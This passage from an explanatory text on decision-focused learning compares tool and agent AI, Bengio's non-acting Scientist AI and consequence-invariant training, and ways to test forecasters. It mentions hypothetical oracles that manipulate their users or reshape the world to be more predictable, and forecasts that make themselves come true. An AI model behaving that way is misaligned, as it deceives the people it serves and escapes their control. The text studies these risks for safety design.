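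Karnofsky calls such software a tool, as opposed to an agent that carries out its own plans. Gwern argues that agents will beat tools because people want to arrive, not just get good advice about a route, and any loss other than the outcome is a stand-in for what they want. Gwern adds that agents learn better because they can choose which data to collect, and that an agent can always match a tool by not acting. This argument takes the premise of decision-focused learning much further. The evidence on decision training supports it only in part, since least squares led to better decisions than training on outcomes when the model was well-specified. The argument also assumes enough data, which is often missing. Gwern also cites Drexler, who argued in 2019 that specialized tools will still win economically.

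Yoshua Bengio, who trained a network on trading profit in the 1990s, now argues that very capable predictors should never learn from the consequences of their outputs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that explains and predicts events but does not act. Its training objective would be independent of interaction with the world and have a single optimum, so that more computing power brings the system closer to the correct probabilities. For extra safety, people can ask it what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect, which removes any benefit from a self-fulfilling prediction.

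Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address this formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They are concerned about *implicit agency*, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. They trace it to imitating people, who have goals, and to rewarding outputs for their effects. To avoid imitation, they would record most text as a claim that someone made, so that the system learns to explain why people say things. To avoid rewarding effects, they require *consequence-invariant* training, in which the loss depends only on a fixed data set and a prior, and nobody chooses between versions of the model based on how their predictions turned out in deployment. Those outcomes may still be included as ordinary observations in the data for a later training run. Separate, readable code takes any actions, and it can withhold an answer if the predicted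 risk of harm is too high.

A predictor might still acquire a harmful goal by accident. Their reply is that a serious plan would require many coordinated errors, which are rare among possible predictors, and that training has no signal that would find them. The central result is

$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \;\le\; C \cdot R ,$$

where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same loss before training, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous at every level of loss and training made them at most a thousand times more common, the probability would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured either number. The paper argues that $C$ is probably small because of consequence-invariance, but the theorem takes a limit on it as a condition. The result also leaves out honest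 mistakes, misuse, and data that someone has chosen in order to mislead. *AI Safety* (2026) accordingly treats Scientist AI as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls around it.

Older work on *oracles*, systems that only answer questions, raised related worries. Gwern lists several from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, such as that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions or change the world to make it more predictable. *Tools want to become agents* adds a problem that does not depend on the training signal. If someone asks a tool for the best plan within their means, and the tool is the most effective means they have, the best plan may be to let the tool act.

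Accuracy scores can reward steering just as a decision loss can, and Bostrom's worries apply to systems trained on them. Suppose there is an even chance of a petrol shortage tomorrow if a forecasting service reports 50%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.25. If it reports 100%, drivers rush to fill their tanks, the shortage becomes certain, and the score is 0. Training on scores from after publication would reward the alarm, but training on the cost of shortages would penalize it. Training for accuracy on old records would not reward it either, because nobody saw the new forecasts on those days and reporting 100% has an expected score of 0.5.

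| Training signal | From a fixed record of the past | From what follows the model's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No reward for steering; favours the honest forecast | Can reward forecasts that make themselves come true |
| Cost of decisions | No reward for steering; many dishonest forecasts are just as good | Can reward forecasts that lower the cost by changing the outcome |

Ordinary decision-focused learning is in the lower left cell. It meets the Scientist AI argument's condition that training use only fixed data, but not its condition that the loss be lowest only at the honest forecast. In Benslimane and colleagues' method, the forecaster that makes the decisions meets neither condition. Their cost estimator also learns from what follows the system's decisions, but its best estimate doesn't depend on those decisions.

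None of this turns a travel-time model into an agent, because a linear formula with 40 outputs cannot carry out a plan, whatever loss it is trained on. Bengio and colleagues argue against training far more capable systems on outcomes, but they offer no experiment that isolates the effect.

### Testing whether a model still predicts

A planner can test how well a trained model still predicts by using its forecasts, without retraining, for purposes that the training did not cover. Suppose a driver can take three routes, with true average times of 10 minutes for A, 9 for B and 15 for C. A decision-trained model forecasts 12, 2 and 11 minutes. A model trained for accuracy, with the same features, data and model family, forecasts 10.4, 8.7 and 14.5. Both sets of forecasts lead the driver to choose B.

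| Use of the forecasts | Best decision | Regret, accuracy-trained twin | Regret, decision-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original choice | B | 0 | 0 |
| A toll on B, worth 2 minutes to the driver | A | 0 | 1 |
| B closes | A | 0 | 5 |
| B against a train that takes 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 minutes | Train for the first three, then B | 0 | 1.8 on average |

The toll changes the objective, so the optimizer adds 2 to the forecast for B, but the decision-trained model still puts B far ahead. The closure changes the constraints and exposes an error in how the model ranks A and C, which did not matter while B was open. The train tests the forecast for B at several thresholds. With enough different thresholds, this comes close to measuring accuracy, as in the rain example.

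Comparing the predictor with a twin trained for accuracy shows whether the decision loss caused the failures. If the twin had failed the same tests, the likelier causes would be an overly simple model family or poor data. Wang and Hasuike made this comparison, using the same linear model and optimizer for both versions. The decision-trained forecasts fluctuated much more than the accuracy-trained ones, so the decision loss probably caused the inflation.

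A model can fail one of these tests and still be predicting. The newsvendor's forecast of 80 fails when the penalty for a lost customer changes, but it is still an accurate estimate of the 80th percentile of demand. Before testing, the planner has to decide which quantity the output is supposed to estimate, and then compare the output with that quantity.

Passing may also reveal little if the planner tried only small changes near the training conditions. It helps to include options that the optimizer seldom chose, because training did the least to make their predictions accurate. This is easy for a delivery company that has past travel times for all roads. ARMMAN's records and a shop's sales show only what followed the decisions that were made, so checking other options requires an experiment or an estimate from similar cases.

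These tests show whether people can rely on the forecasts, but not whether publishing them changes the outcome. The petrol service's forecast of a 100% chance of shortage would prove correct every day it was published. To detect the effect of publication, the service could make a forecast every morning but withhold it on randomly chosen days. On those days, a shortage would follow a forecast of 100% only about half the time.
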